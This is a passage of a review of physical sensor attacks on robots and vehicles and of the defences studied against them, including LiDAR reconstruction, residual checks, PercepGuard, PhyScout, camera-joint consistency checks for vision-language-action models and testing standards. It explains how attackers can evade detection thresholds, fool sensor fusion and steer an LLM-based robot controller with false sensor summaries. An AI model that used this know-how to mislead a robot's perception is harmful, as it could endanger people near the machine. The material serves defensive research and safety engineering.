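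The team then jammed a real LiDAR that records 96 lasers together, which it had developed with a manufacturer. The data contained 3,106 labelled vehicles between 3.4 and 59 metres away. Jamming reduced detection almost to zero. After reconstruction, the best detector found 92% of the hidden vehicles when the LiDAR was stationary and 73% in driving scenes at up to about 30 kilometres per hour. PULSAR-Net had never trained on real attacks, so this is good evidence that the method carries over from simulation. The researchers couldn't repeat the drives without jamming, and some of the other 27% may be vehicles the detector would have missed anyway.

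The method needs a LiDAR that provides its waveforms. A scan with 32 rows and 1,800 directions has 57,600 waveforms of 800 time steps each, or about 46 million values. PULSAR-Net processed about 32 scans a second on an RTX 5090, a high-end desktop graphics card. That is fast enough for a car, whose perception software typically runs 10 to 20 times a second, but a small robot may not have the space or battery for such a card. A smaller version of the network processed 70 scans a second and recovered 81% of the points.

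An attacker who knows how PULSAR-Net works might send a different pattern to each receiver. The researchers argue that this would require aiming several beams, each no more than a millimetre wide, at a moving LiDAR from distances such as 100 metres. They didn't test this attack, but their training data included pulses with random timing and strength, which makes the network less dependent on a regular pattern. A beam strong enough to saturate the receivers throughout the measurement would be a different problem, because the waveform would no longer contain the real reflection.

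PULSAR-Net can also create objects that aren't there, and the team didn't measure how often this happens during driving. They recommend running it only after a separate detector has found jamming, while the vehicle slows down or heads for a safe place. A partly reconstructed scene is much better for these maneuvers than random points.

### Finding laser marks in a camera's picture

A camera has no equivalent set of alternative waveforms, but software can check its images for the marks a laser leaves. Simple alarms aren't enough, since the one in *They See Me Rollin'* detected blinding but missed most stripes.

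Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the Beam*, built a detector for two laser patterns that need no adjusting during an attack, bright streaks and neon-green circles. Both patterns made objects harder to recognise and interfered with the combination of camera and LiDAR data. The detector combines simple image filters and colour statistics, which reveal the more obvious marks, with geometric features, which are also needed to find fainter ones.

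The detector was more than 90% accurate on a compact computer, and Solanki and colleagues describe it as working in real time. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, it would have to check each one within about 33 milliseconds. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often the detector would interrupt normal driving. If it wrongly flagged 5% of clean pictures, it would raise more than one false alarm a second, so the software would need to detect the marks in several pictures before acting.

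The fixed patterns make the attack easier both to carry out and to detect. An attacker who knew which features the detector used could change the colour, shape or brightness of the light to avoid detection. High accuracy on two known patterns is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch such an attack.

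## Can a robot catch false readings by comparing its sensors?

A robot can check its sensors against each other without knowing anything about the attack, because they all measure the same physical world. If the wheel sensors show the robot moving towards a fixed wall at 1 metre per second, but the distance sensor shows the wall getting no closer, at least one reading is wrong. A detector for laser marks, by contrast, works only if its designers know which marks to look for.

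### Predicting the next reading

Software can predict a reading from the other sensors, from the previous moment and from the robot's own commands. Let *x*ₜ₋₁ be the robot's last estimated state, such as its position and speed, and *u*ₜ₋₁ the command it then sent to its motors. The predicted reading is

*ẑ*ₜ = *h*(*f*(*x*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ₋₁)),

where *f* predicts the new state and *h* predicts what the sensor should measure there. The difference between the actual reading *z*ₜ and the prediction is called the residual:

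*r*ₜ = *z*ₜ − *ẑ*ₜ, with an alarm if |*r*ₜ| / σ > τ.

Here σ is the typical size of the residual in normal operation and τ is a threshold. Suppose a robot 5 metres from a wall drives towards it at 1 metre per second. A tenth of a second later, its LiDAR should measure 4.9 metres. If it measures 4.4 metres, the residual is −0.5 metres. If σ is 5 centimetres, this residual is ten times the typical size, so a threshold of 4 would catch it.

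The same threshold allows errors of up to 20 centimetres. If the software predicts each scan only from the one before, an attacker can move a false wall by 19 centimetres per scan without triggering the alarm. At ten scans a second, the wall is 1.9 metres out of place after one second. Comparing the scans with the wheel-sensor readings over the whole second would reveal the error, which is why ISD-SLAM keeps dead reckoning separate from its LiDAR position.

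*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares detected objects with those expected from earlier motion. It reports a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91% for false cars, and the check runs 41 times a second. It leaves attacks that inject points into many consecutive scans to future work, although a patient attacker would choose that kind.

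### The false-alarm problem

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 108 false alarms an hour.

A robot can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged frames in a row, but this helps less than it would if errors were independent, because the causes, such as low sun or a wet floor, usually last longer than one frame. With independent errors, two wrongly flagged frames in a row would occur with a probability of 0.001², or about once in nine hours. The table compares independent errors with errors that come in runs, assuming that each wrongly flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. A run counts as one alarm.

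| Flagged frames required in a row | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if errors come in runs | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 an hour | 11 an hour | None |
| 2 | 1 in 9 hours | 10 an hour | 0.03 s |
| 3 | 1 in 9,300 hours | 9 an hour | 0.07 s |
| 30 | Practically none | 1 in 2 hours | 0.97 s |

When errors tend to occur in consecutive frames, waiting three frames before raising an alarm barely helps. Waiting 30 frames helps more, but a vehicle at 20 metres per second travels 19 metres in that time. Tracker hijacking needed only two or three attacked frames, so the attack could end before the alarm sounded.

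Attacks are also rare. Suppose a check raises one false alarm every nine hours and an attack occurs in one hour out of 10,000. The robot gets more than 1,000 false alarms for every real attack, so it can't treat each alarm as proof of an attack.

### An object's motion against its label

PercepGuard checks whether an object's movement matches the label the camera software gave it. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, designed it to detect attacks that change an object's label, such as making a car look like a pedestrian. A neural network predicts the object's type from the position, shape and movement of the boxes that the tracker has drawn around it over time. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

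The method examines boxes instead of pixels, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker changed the picture. Man and colleagues found that five frames were enough, which they count as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their test videos had five frames a second, so five frames covered a full second of movement. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, which may make the sequence harder to classify.

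The researchers tested PercepGuard by digitally adding adversarial patches to real and simulated driving videos. The table shows how often it caught attacks that used the largest patches to get a car misclassified as a person.

| Attack | Video | Information used by the check | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, attacker unaware of the check | Real | Boxes | 100% |
| Patch designed to evade the check | Real | Boxes | 86% |
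| Evasive pattern over more than half the picture | Real | Boxes | 42% |
| Patch designed to evade the check | Simulated | Boxes and speeds | 99% |
| Same, plus false LiDAR and speed readings | Simulated | Boxes and speeds | 73% |

A patch can change the shape of the box a detector draws around an object until it resembles a pedestrian's. Checking the detection against the vehicle's own speed makes the attack harder to hide, because a pedestrian can't stay just ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour.

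The team also drove behind a vehicle that displayed the patterns on a 40-inch screen, and in other runs projected them onto the vehicle. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed the other two when both vehicles were moving at about 3 kilometres per hour.

The false-alarm rate is a bigger obstacle. PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of objects in the real videos and 8% in the simulated ones. On a street with 20 tracked objects, a 5% rate would produce one false alarm on average. PercepGuard also did less well in tests by other researchers. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 attacked sequences and reports an F1 score of 0.781, a measure that combines precision and recall. On an equal mix of clean and attacked sequences, 99% detection with 5% false alarms would give an F1 score of about 0.97.

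PercepGuard also misses attacks that leave the label correct. *FlyTrap* tested it on one version of the umbrella attack that draws a tracking drone closer, and PercepGuard raised an alarm 2.8% of the time on average. That is below its 5% false-alarm rate on normal video, so an alarm would not be evidence of an attack. PercepGuard probably misses the attack because the target is labeled a person throughout, and its box shrinks as it would if the person were walking away.

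A later check, described in *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), examines an object's parts, such as a person's pose, as well as its outline. *VOGUES* reports that evading the check takes perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. The check raised more alarms under the *FlyTrap* attack than during normal tracking. *FlyTrap* attributes this to its pattern fooling the detector inconsistently from frame to frame.

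### Conflicts between the camera and everything else

PhyScout uses the camera to check other sensors and the software's conclusions. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, pick out corners and edges in successive pictures and calculate where these points lie in three dimensions. They then predict where the points should appear in the next picture if the car's estimated position and surroundings are correct. The residual is

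*e*ₜ = *z*ₜ − *h*(*x*′ₜ, *y*′ₜ),

where *z*ₜ is the observed position of the points in the picture, *x*′ₜ the car's estimated position and *y*′ₜ its estimated surroundings.

If a robot's estimated position drifts 0.2 metres to the side, a point 20 metres ahead should move by 10 pixels in the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the robot hasn't actually moved sideways, the point stays in place, and after ten such steps the prediction is off by 100 pixels. The table shows the pattern that raises an alarm for each kind of attack.

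| False conclusion | Pattern that raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| The car is suddenly somewhere else | The position jumps but the scenery continues smoothly |
| The car is drifting | The scenery doesn't move as the drift predicts |
| An obstacle is ahead | Points inside its box don't fit the reported distance |
| A real obstacle has gone | Its box disappears but its points stay where expected |
| An object has changed type | Its label changes but its points don't |

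In simulation, Xu and colleagues moved the car's reported position by 0.2 units per frame. The picture error rose to 132, above the alarm threshold of 40. They report that PhyScout detected every type of attack within 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card. They also report that it remained reliable on a physical vehicle at the speeds and image resolutions they tested.

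The researchers simulated attacks by editing messages inside the driving software. No laser or radio signal reached a sensor, and the camera pictures that PhyScout relies on were not altered. The researchers acknowledge that using one camera as the reference creates a single point of failure. They exclude large changes to the picture, very dim light and heavy fog, so PhyScout is not designed to handle a laser that blinds the camera.

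They also chose the thresholds after seeing how the errors changed in five scenarios for each attack, which makes clean separation less surprising. The test for hidden obstacles can raise an alarm without an attack, because detectors often miss real objects, and this produces the same pattern of a missing box and unchanged points. Such an alarm is still useful because the obstacle is real, but it isn't evidence of an attacker.

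### A robot arm's joints against its camera

A robot arm can check its camera against its joint sensors by looking for its own hand in the picture. The joint sensors show where the hand is, so software can calculate where it should appear. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) compare this expected position with the one suggested by the visual features of a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

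Their method needs the arm's shape, its joint angles and the camera's exact position. From these it marks the patches of the picture that should contain the wrist, palm and gripper. It then scores every patch by how much more its features resemble those of the robot than those of the background, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The mismatch is

*D* = √( Σₖ *w*ₖ · *d*ₖ² ),

where *w*ₖ is the weight of patch *k* and *d*ₖ its distance from the nearest patch where the robot should be. In a normal picture, nearly all the weight lies on the robot and *D* is close to zero. If an adversarial pattern eight patches away attracts a tenth of the weight, *D* rises to √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5 patches.

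When *D* exceeds a threshold, the method finds the parts of the picture that contribute most to the mismatch and stops the model from using them, a few at a time, until *D* falls again. It needs no retraining and no examples of attacks.

Wang and colleagues tested it with OpenVLA and π₀ on LIBERO's simulated tasks, and with OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm. They used seven kinds of printed-style adversarial patches against OpenVLA and three against π₀, and also inserted a picture of a second robot arm into the scene. None of these attacks injected a physical signal. They cited the laser, projection and other sensor attacks in *Phantom Menace* but didn't test them.

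| Test | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated, by attack and task group | 53–78% | 0–10% | 40–75% |
| π₀, simulated, strongest patch, average | 92% | 21% | 89% |
| OpenVLA, real arm, 20 trials | 95% | 25% | 80% |

The method detected the attack in all 20 trials on the real arm. In simulation, it flagged 97.8% of attacked pictures for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π₀, with false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. At ten pictures a second, a rate of 1.7% means about 600 false alarms an hour. These false alarms do little harm because each one only makes the model ignore a few parts of one picture. When there was no attack, OpenVLA's average success rate was 68% with or without the defence.

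Comparing sensors helped detect the inserted robot arm. The arm looked natural, and four of the five picture-only detectors in the study did little better than chance at recognising it with OpenVLA (AUC of 0.50 to 0.53), while the joint comparison reached 0.97. Patches that the researchers designed to evade the comparison lost most of their effect on the robot.

The method would miss an attack that disturbs only the object the robot has to pick up and leaves the arm's appearance intact. It also assumes that the joint sensors are always correct. The researchers suggest that it could reveal a delayed camera, because the arm would appear where it used to be, but they didn't measure this. That would help with frozen pictures like those in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, but probably not with a wrist camera, because the gripper appears in nearly the same place however the arm moves.

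### A controller with nothing to compare

Some robots use a general language model to choose actions from written descriptions of their surroundings. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested what happens when such a description is false. A program grouped 360 distance readings into eight directions and wrote a summary of which were clear. The model received the summary in its instructions and chose whether to drive forward, turn left or stop.

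False summaries produced the intended action in all 90 runs. A false obstacle in front made the robot turn, and false obstacles on all sides made it stop. It also stopped when the summary listed the front as clear and the other seven directions as blocked, although it could have driven forward.

These 90 runs tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on three summaries, 30 times each. Its responses were consistent, but the runs are little evidence of how other models would respond. Dorzhiev notes that the 100% result was to be expected because the controller did not check the summary against data from another sensor or an earlier moment.

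A program published the false data on the robot's internal network, with no physical attack and no live LiDAR running. An attacker with that access could also send commands straight to the motors, but false distances are harder to notice because the robot's logs show a sensible response to an obstacle. Authenticating the messages would block this attack.

### When fusion follows the false sensor

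A robot that combines sensors doesn't automatically compare them. Fusion software commonly weights each reading by its expected accuracy. For two position readings *z*₁ and *z*₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is

*x̂* = (*z*₁/σ₁² + *z*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose a robot's expected error is 0.1 metres for satellite navigation and 0.5 metres for LiDAR, because it is in an open area with few landmarks for the LiDAR to detect. The satellite reading gets 96% of the weight in the combined position estimate. If an attacker shifts that reading by 2 metres, the combined estimate moves by 1.92 metres.

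A residual test against that estimate then flags the wrong sensor. The false satellite reading is only 8 centimetres from the estimate, within its normal error, while the correct LiDAR reading is 1.92 metres away, nearly four times its normal error, so software that discards outliers would reject the LiDAR reading. With only two sensors, a robot can detect a mismatch but can't tell from the mismatch alone which reading to reject.

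Shen and colleagues showed in 2020 that false satellite signals could shift a position estimate fused from several sensors. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) examined attacks on fused positioning in cars that were cruising fast, accelerating from a standstill or speeding up in a turn.

Comparison also fails if both sensors make the same mistake. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues used a physical object to mislead both at once. If neither the camera nor the LiDAR leads to a detection, the results agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. A third sensor helps only if the same attack doesn't affect it.

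Extra sensors can weaken a check if the attacker controls them too. In a simulation by Man and colleagues, PercepGuard caught 73% of attacks when the attacker controlled the camera, LiDAR and speed sensor. It caught 86% when it used no speed data. The figures come from different datasets, but the researchers also attribute the drop to the extra inputs. They argue that coordinating three attacks would be extremely difficult in practice.

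### What to do after an alarm

If a robot responds to an alarm by stopping, an attacker who can trigger alarms can easily disable it. Stopping can also be dangerous. Xu and colleagues point out that forced braking on a highway can cause a rear-end collision. A drone or a self-balancing robot falls if it cuts its motors. A robot arm can usually freeze, but its gripper may have to keep holding a heavy object, and an arm that has trapped someone's hand needs to move away.

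A robot can instead reduce its speed to suit the sensors it still trusts. If those sensors work up to a distance *d*, it should be able to stop within that distance:

*v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*,

where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its braking rate. With a range of 10 metres, a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the limit is about 7.8 metres per second, or 28 kilometres per hour. A car travelling faster should slow down gradually if the traffic behind it is close, unless another sensor confirms an obstacle ahead.

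A robot with half a metre of clearance on each side could travel about 50 metres on dead reckoning that drifts by 1%, perhaps enough to leave a junction or reach the side of a road. The robot also needs a rule for when to trust the suspect sensor again. If one normal reading is enough, an attacker can repeatedly regain influence by switching the signal on and off.

A robot's response to a mismatch should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Ignoring part of an image for one frame does little harm, so a robot can do it at the first sign of a mismatch. An emergency stop on a busy road needs stronger evidence, such as agreement between two independent checks, but waiting for that evidence leaves less distance to stop. Wang and colleagues tested detection and response together. Man and colleagues didn't study planning and control, so PercepGuard's detection rates don't show whether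 a vehicle would have avoided a crash.

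## How should a robot's exposure be judged and tested?

Choosing defences for a robot requires estimating which attacks could harm it in practice. That depends on whether the signal changes the sensor's reading, whether the changed reading misleads the perception software, and whether the robot then does harm. Papers often establish only the first or second of these but present the result as if it settled the third.

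In *Rolling Colors*'s roadside laser test, for example, the beam usually reached the moving car's camera, but the software reported the intended wrong colour in only 28% of trials. *Rolling Colors* studied the third question only in a simulator.

The overall risk from an attempted attack is a product:

*P*(harm) = *P*(reading changes) × *P*(software misled, if the reading changes) × *P*(harm, if the software is misled).

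If the three successive stages of an attack succeed 90%, 60% and 10% of the time, each measured only when the previous stage has succeeded, the attack causes harm in 5.4% of attempts. A paper could truthfully report a success rate of 90%, 60% or 5.4%, depending on where its experiment began and ended.

### Where attacks on vehicles break down

In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues traced this chain through 121 papers, covering self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They sorted the attacks into 34 categories and drew a graph for each, from the injected signal to the physical result. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to continue, such as "the LiDAR dominates sensor fusion" or "the false object is close to the vehicle".

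Researchers have tested sensor fusion less than any other condition. An object that disappears from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had evaluated only 4 against a system that combines sensors. The other 55 might still work against such a system, since it can follow a sensor that is giving false data, but their published success rates don't show that they would.

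Many attacks also have to succeed in several frames in a row, because tracking software tolerates brief errors. In one study of motion prediction, which forecasts where other road users will go, keeping the forecast wrong for six frames was much harder than for one.

A false obstacle has to appear close ahead to make a car brake hard, but nearby objects produce dense, detailed data that are difficult to imitate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider a convincing false object within 5 metres difficult to create on a modern LiDAR. They describe a more practical attack, in which the attacker creates a moving false car further away and the prediction software forecasts that it will cross the vehicle's path. The vehicle may then brake to avoid the predicted collision. For this to work, the false car must remain consistent over many frames.

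Simplified test systems can leave out other obstacles to an attack. Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a self-driving car. Earlier studies attacked a neural predictor that Baidu's Apollo platform uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths objects' paths and may make no prediction for objects that barely move. One published attack makes a parked car appear about to drive off, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that Apollo wouldn't predict any motion for that car.

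The graphs are expert judgements, not measurements. Two specialists drew each graph independently and then resolved their differences. Fifteen other researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53% approved of how they represent uncertainty. This check shows that the graphs describe the papers fairly, but it does not show that they predict what a real vehicle would do.

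The survey also excludes vehicles run by a single end-to-end network or a foundation model. Many of the stages that can stop an error, such as the tracker's rules, don't exist as separate parts in a vision-language-action (VLA) model, so a robot arm run by one needs its own tests.

### Attacks that researchers had overlooked

The survey also lists 12 routes in these graphs that no published attack had used. Some combine known methods, such as attacking the camera and LiDAR together or falsifying satellite navigation and IMU readings at once. Others exploit the planning software, for example by placing false objects beside the road to make an overcautious vehicle stop. An attacker could also use several attacks in sequence to keep a vehicle stuck at a junction.

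Zhang, Luo and colleagues tried three of the routes on recorded driving data from nuScenes:

| Error introduced | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| A car's label changes to "motorcycle" for half a second | The tracker drops the car's history, and the software makes no prediction for it |
| LiDAR data arrive one second late | The detector misses a vehicle 10 metres ahead |
| The vehicle's own position is wrong by less than a metre | The predictor forecasts that another vehicle will accelerate towards it |

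The researchers inserted the errors into the data themselves, so the examples answer part of the second question but don't show whether a physical signal could produce the errors or whether a car would crash.

### The main attacks compared

The table lists the experiments from earlier sections. Each distance is the longest at which the experiment showed an effect, so controlling the result usually required a shorter distance. The equipment differed too much between experiments to rank them by distance.

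| Attack | Access and distance | Line of sight | Timing | After the signal ends | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser stripe on a camera | Roadside, 40–80 m | To the lens | Needed to place the stripe | Picture recovers | Moving car's camera; driving simulated |
| Flickering lamp on a sign | Lamp that can light the sign | To the sign | In step with the camera's frames | Picture recovers | Moving car's camera |
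| Projected or displayed "phantom" | Projector or digital billboard | To the surface | About 0.4 s for the Tesla tested | Image disappears | Commercial car braked |
| Radio on a CCD camera | Up to 1 m | Not needed | Needed to place a pattern | Picture recovers | Bench |
| Radio on a CMOS camera's link | About 30 cm, or attached | Not needed | Needed to place a strip | An old part of a frame may remain briefly | Dashcam in a car |
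| Laser hides objects from a LiDAR | Roadside, up to 110 m | To the LiDAR | No pulse prediction | Detection can recover within a scan | Moving car; small vehicle hit a model |
| Laser adds a wall to a LiDAR scan | Roadside, up to 110 m | To the LiDAR | Pulses must be predictable | Position errors may remain | Moving car; small vehicle stopped |
| Sound on a motion sensor | Up to 7.8 m | Clear path helps | Needed to steer, not to disrupt | False heading may remain | Drone crashed, speaker attached |
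| Radio on a robot fingertip | Under 1 cm | Not needed | None to disrupt | Dropped object stays dropped | Bench; grip simulated |
| False timestamps | Network or device access | Not needed | Depends on the method | Lasts as long as the access | Computer network; driving simulated |

Only four rows include a physical response by a vehicle or drone: the phantom, the two LiDAR attacks and sound. Of these, only the phantom tests used an unmodified commercial car. The LiDAR tests are the strongest evidence that a fast-moving target can be attacked from a distance, but the vehicles that reacted were small and slow. The drone carried the speaker that made it crash, so that test provides little evidence of what a person on the ground could do with a loudspeaker.

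### What has happened outside research

Accidents outside the laboratory show that light can permanently damage a camera. At the CES trade show in January 2019, a visitor photographed a LiDAR made by the American company AEye and afterwards found coloured spots and lines in all his pictures. In 2025, a video showed the LiDAR on a Volvo EX90 damaging a phone's camera, and Volvo advised people not to point cameras directly at the sensor. Some LiDARs can use a stronger beam without harming eyes because the front of the eye absorbs their wavelength before it reaches the retina, but a camera lens can pass that light to the image sensor and let it cause damage.

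These cameras belonged to bystanders, but a robot's camera contains similar parts. The purple stripes that led to *GlitchHiker* also began as accidental faults in phones and webcams.

Armed forces are well documented to jam and falsify satellite navigation signals in and around war zones. The attacks on cameras, LiDARs, motion sensors and touch sensors described in earlier sections all come from experiments.

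A lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks happen, because a successful one may look like a software fault. Once the beam is gone, the sensor works normally, and the log contains readings in the usual format. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes an imagined case in which a forklift's emergency brake fails to react to a worker, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. An investigator there couldn't identify an attack either.

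A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If *N* robots work for a year without a confirmed attack, and investigators would recognise and report a share *q* of attacks, the data are compatible at the usual 95% level with a yearly rate of up to about

3 / (*N* · *q*).

For a fleet of 10,000 robots, the limit is 3 attacks if investigators would recognise every attack, and 300, or 3% of the fleet, if they would recognise only one in a hundred. Better records would lower this limit even if the number of attacks stayed the same. A robot could save a few seconds of raw sensor data, exposure settings and motor commands whenever it stops suddenly or its sensors disagree.

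### What approval tests measure

Manufacturers already test robots for electromagnetic immunity, the ability to keep working near radios, motors and other electrical equipment. In a typical test, laboratory staff expose the robot to a standard radio signal at a fixed field strength, raise the frequency in steps and watch for malfunctions.

An attacker can choose a different signal, such as the ones that *GlitchHiker* and *GhostShot* timed to a camera's readout. Staff who check only that the video keeps running may also miss a subtle failure, such as a false object in the picture.

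Distance matters as well. Far from a simple antenna, the field in volts per metre is roughly

*E* = √(30*P*) / *d*,

where *P* is the transmitted power in watts and *d* the distance in metres. A common test level for industrial equipment is 10 volts per metre. By this formula, a tenth of a watt produces that field at 17 centimetres and more at shorter distances, although the formula becomes unreliable so close to the antenna. A weak transmitter attached to a robot can therefore exceed the level that the robot passed.

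Immunity tests also cover only electrical disturbances, so passing one doesn't show that a robot can withstand lasers. Ordinary vibration tests usually stop at around 2,000 hertz, far below the resonant frequency of most gyroscopes.

Functional-safety engineers assess how likely a safety function is to fail dangerously, for example through a broken wire, a worn part or a design error. For many robot safety functions, the target is less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Engineers meet it partly by duplicating components. If each of two sensors is faulty for one hour in 1,000, and the faults are independent, both are faulty for one hour in a million.

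An attacker who disturbs both sensors at once breaks the assumption that they fail independently. Safety engineers allow for shared causes such as heat or a failed power supply, but their failure rates come from chance events, not deliberate attacks. Tests of sensor failure remain useful, because a robot that stops safely when a sensor breaks will often also stop safely when a laser blinds the sensor. They give much less assurance that the robot will cope with a false reading that looks normal.

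### Standards and law

Five standards and laws are relevant to these risks, but none prescribes a test in which someone directs a laser, a sound or a timed radio signal at a robot's sensors.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | How carmakers analyse and manage cybersecurity risks | Published in 2021 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity conditions for approving vehicle types | In the EU, all new cars since July 2024 |
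| ISO 10218 | Safety of industrial robots, now including cybersecurity that affects safety | New edition in 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Health and safety of machines, including many robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Cybersecurity of products with digital elements | Main date of application 11 December 2027 |

A European Commission text extends UN Regulation 155 to "L-category" vehicles, which are lighter vehicles with two, three or four wheels. The extension applies to new vehicle types from 11 December 2027 and to existing types from 11 June 2029.

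*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is probably the most important of these for a warehouse robot in Europe. Under it, software can count as a safety component, meaning a separately sold part whose failure would endanger people. The regulation excludes motor vehicles and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes many household appliances that other EU laws cover, so a warehouse robot and a robot vacuum cleaner can fall under different rules.

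The original text of the Machinery Regulation gave 14 January 2027 as the date for replacing the old machinery law, and IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists a correction to 20 January. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers ask the Commission to postpone two requirements, one on protection against corruption and one on the safety and reliability of control systems, until the Cyber Resilience Act applies. They argue that the requirements are unclear and that the supporting standards were not expected until late 2026. IBF Solutions reports delays to one of these standards, prEN 50742, which covers protection against corruption. The European Trade Union Confederation opposes any postponement, and the official consolidated text of 29 May 2026 lists no amendment granting one.

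The unclear wording matters for sensor attacks. Protection against corruption easily fits a changed file or a forged network message, but it is much less obvious whether it also covers a genuine camera that records a malicious light. A manufacturer could reasonably read it either way until a standard settles the point.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* lists anti-collision devices and human-detecting vision systems as examples of machine parts that could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which EU lawmakers agreed on in May 2026, removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. According to Social Europe, the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead.

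Poor incident records can affect the law, because the European Commission considers past accidents and "close calls" when it decides which machines need stricter assessment. Attacks that nobody recognises are missing from that evidence. However, the European Union's regulation also allows a machine that presents a serious potential risk to go on the strictest list without a record of repeated accidents, if the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain.

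### Testing the whole robot

Since passing the existing tests isn't enough, a manufacturer has to test the robot's behaviour under attack. In their survey of embodied agents, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the attack's success rate separately for each stage. If the robot's plan changes as the attacker intended in 60 of 100 tasks, and the attacker achieves the physical goal in 12, the planning success rate is 60% and the execution success rate is 12%. The ratio of the second rate to the first, 0.2, measures how much the rest of the robot reduces the damage. A VLA model may have no readable plan, in which case testers can measure how far its movements depart from normal.

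Testers should run every attack on the same set of tasks and include only tasks that the robot completes without interference. Otherwise, ordinary failures inflate the attack's success rate. If a robot already fails 30% of its tasks and an attack raises that to 50%, the attack accounts for 20 percentage points, not 50.

Defences also need more than one score, because a robot that refused every task would reduce attack success to zero but be useless. Liu and colleagues therefore call for reporting normal task success, false stops, delay, frequency of intervention and recovery alongside the reduction in successful attacks.

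They propose three levels of testing. The first uses simulators, which allow thousands of repetitions but often simplify vision, communication delays and emergency stops. The second checks whether a simulated disturbance can be reproduced on a real sensor. This check would have exposed the weakness in *Phantom Menace*, whose simulated laser blinding never saturated a pixel. The third uses a complete robot, with a safety cage, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

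### A warehouse robot as an example

One example is a wheeled robot that drives through aisles at up to 1.5 metres per second and picks items from shelves. It uses LiDAR to find its position and stop for people, cameras to identify items, an IMU to help track its heading, and touch sensors to control its gripper. Staff and visitors share the aisles.

The first step is to list where a false signal could enter and rank the entry points by the attacker's reach and the worst likely outcome.

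| Rank | Entry point | Attacker's position | Worst likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LiDAR, by laser | In view, perhaps tens of metres away | Robot misses a person |
| 2 | Clocks and sensor messages | On the warehouse network | Several robots act on old positions |
| 3 | Cameras, by laser or lamp | In view of the lens or the shelf | Wrong item, or a collision between arm and shelf |
| 4 | IMU, by sound | Within a few metres, following the robot | Robot turns towards shelving |
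| 5 | Camera and LiDAR electronics, by radio | Within about a metre, or on the robot | Missing or false objects |
| 6 | Gripper, by radio | About a centimetre from the fingertip | Dropped or crushed item |

The order depends on the robot and on who attacks it. If this robot's cameras also triggered stops for people, they would rank beside the LiDAR. If the gripper handled bottles of acid, a dropped item could be the worst outcome on the list. A visitor can't easily keep a transmitter next to a moving robot, but a maintenance worker could attach one, which would move the radio attacks close to the top.

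The first investment should be in the LiDAR. A LiDAR with timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting makes it harder for an attacker to insert false objects, but it may still fail to detect real ones. The robot therefore needs a second sensor that detects people by a different physical principle, such as radar.

How the robot combines the two sensors matters just as much. Suppose each sensor independently misses 2% of people in normal use, and a laser then makes the LiDAR miss everyone.

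| Rule for stopping | People missed, no attack | People missed, LiDAR attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors have to detect the person | About 4% | 100% |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.04% | 2% |

The second rule is much safer for people, but it makes the robot stop for either sensor's false alarms and lets an attacker halt it by fooling just one sensor. In a warehouse, where stopping is usually safe, that is a reasonable trade-off. The manufacturer could reduce unnecessary stops by letting fixed cameras or other robots confirm that an aisle is clear. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that such cooperation depends on reliable communication and on which machines the robot can trust.

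Simpler measures may be enough for the lower ranks. The robot can authenticate its sensor messages, compare its IMU readings with its wheel motion, and reject a grip-force reading that jumps while the finger motors' current stays the same. Checking for unfamiliar devices after maintenance takes little effort and addresses radio attacks that would fail from a distance but could work from a device planted close to the robot.

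The stopping distance sets the main pass criterion. If a person walks towards the robot, the two close the gap together, so the robot has to detect the person at a distance of at least

*S* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *u*·(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *m*,

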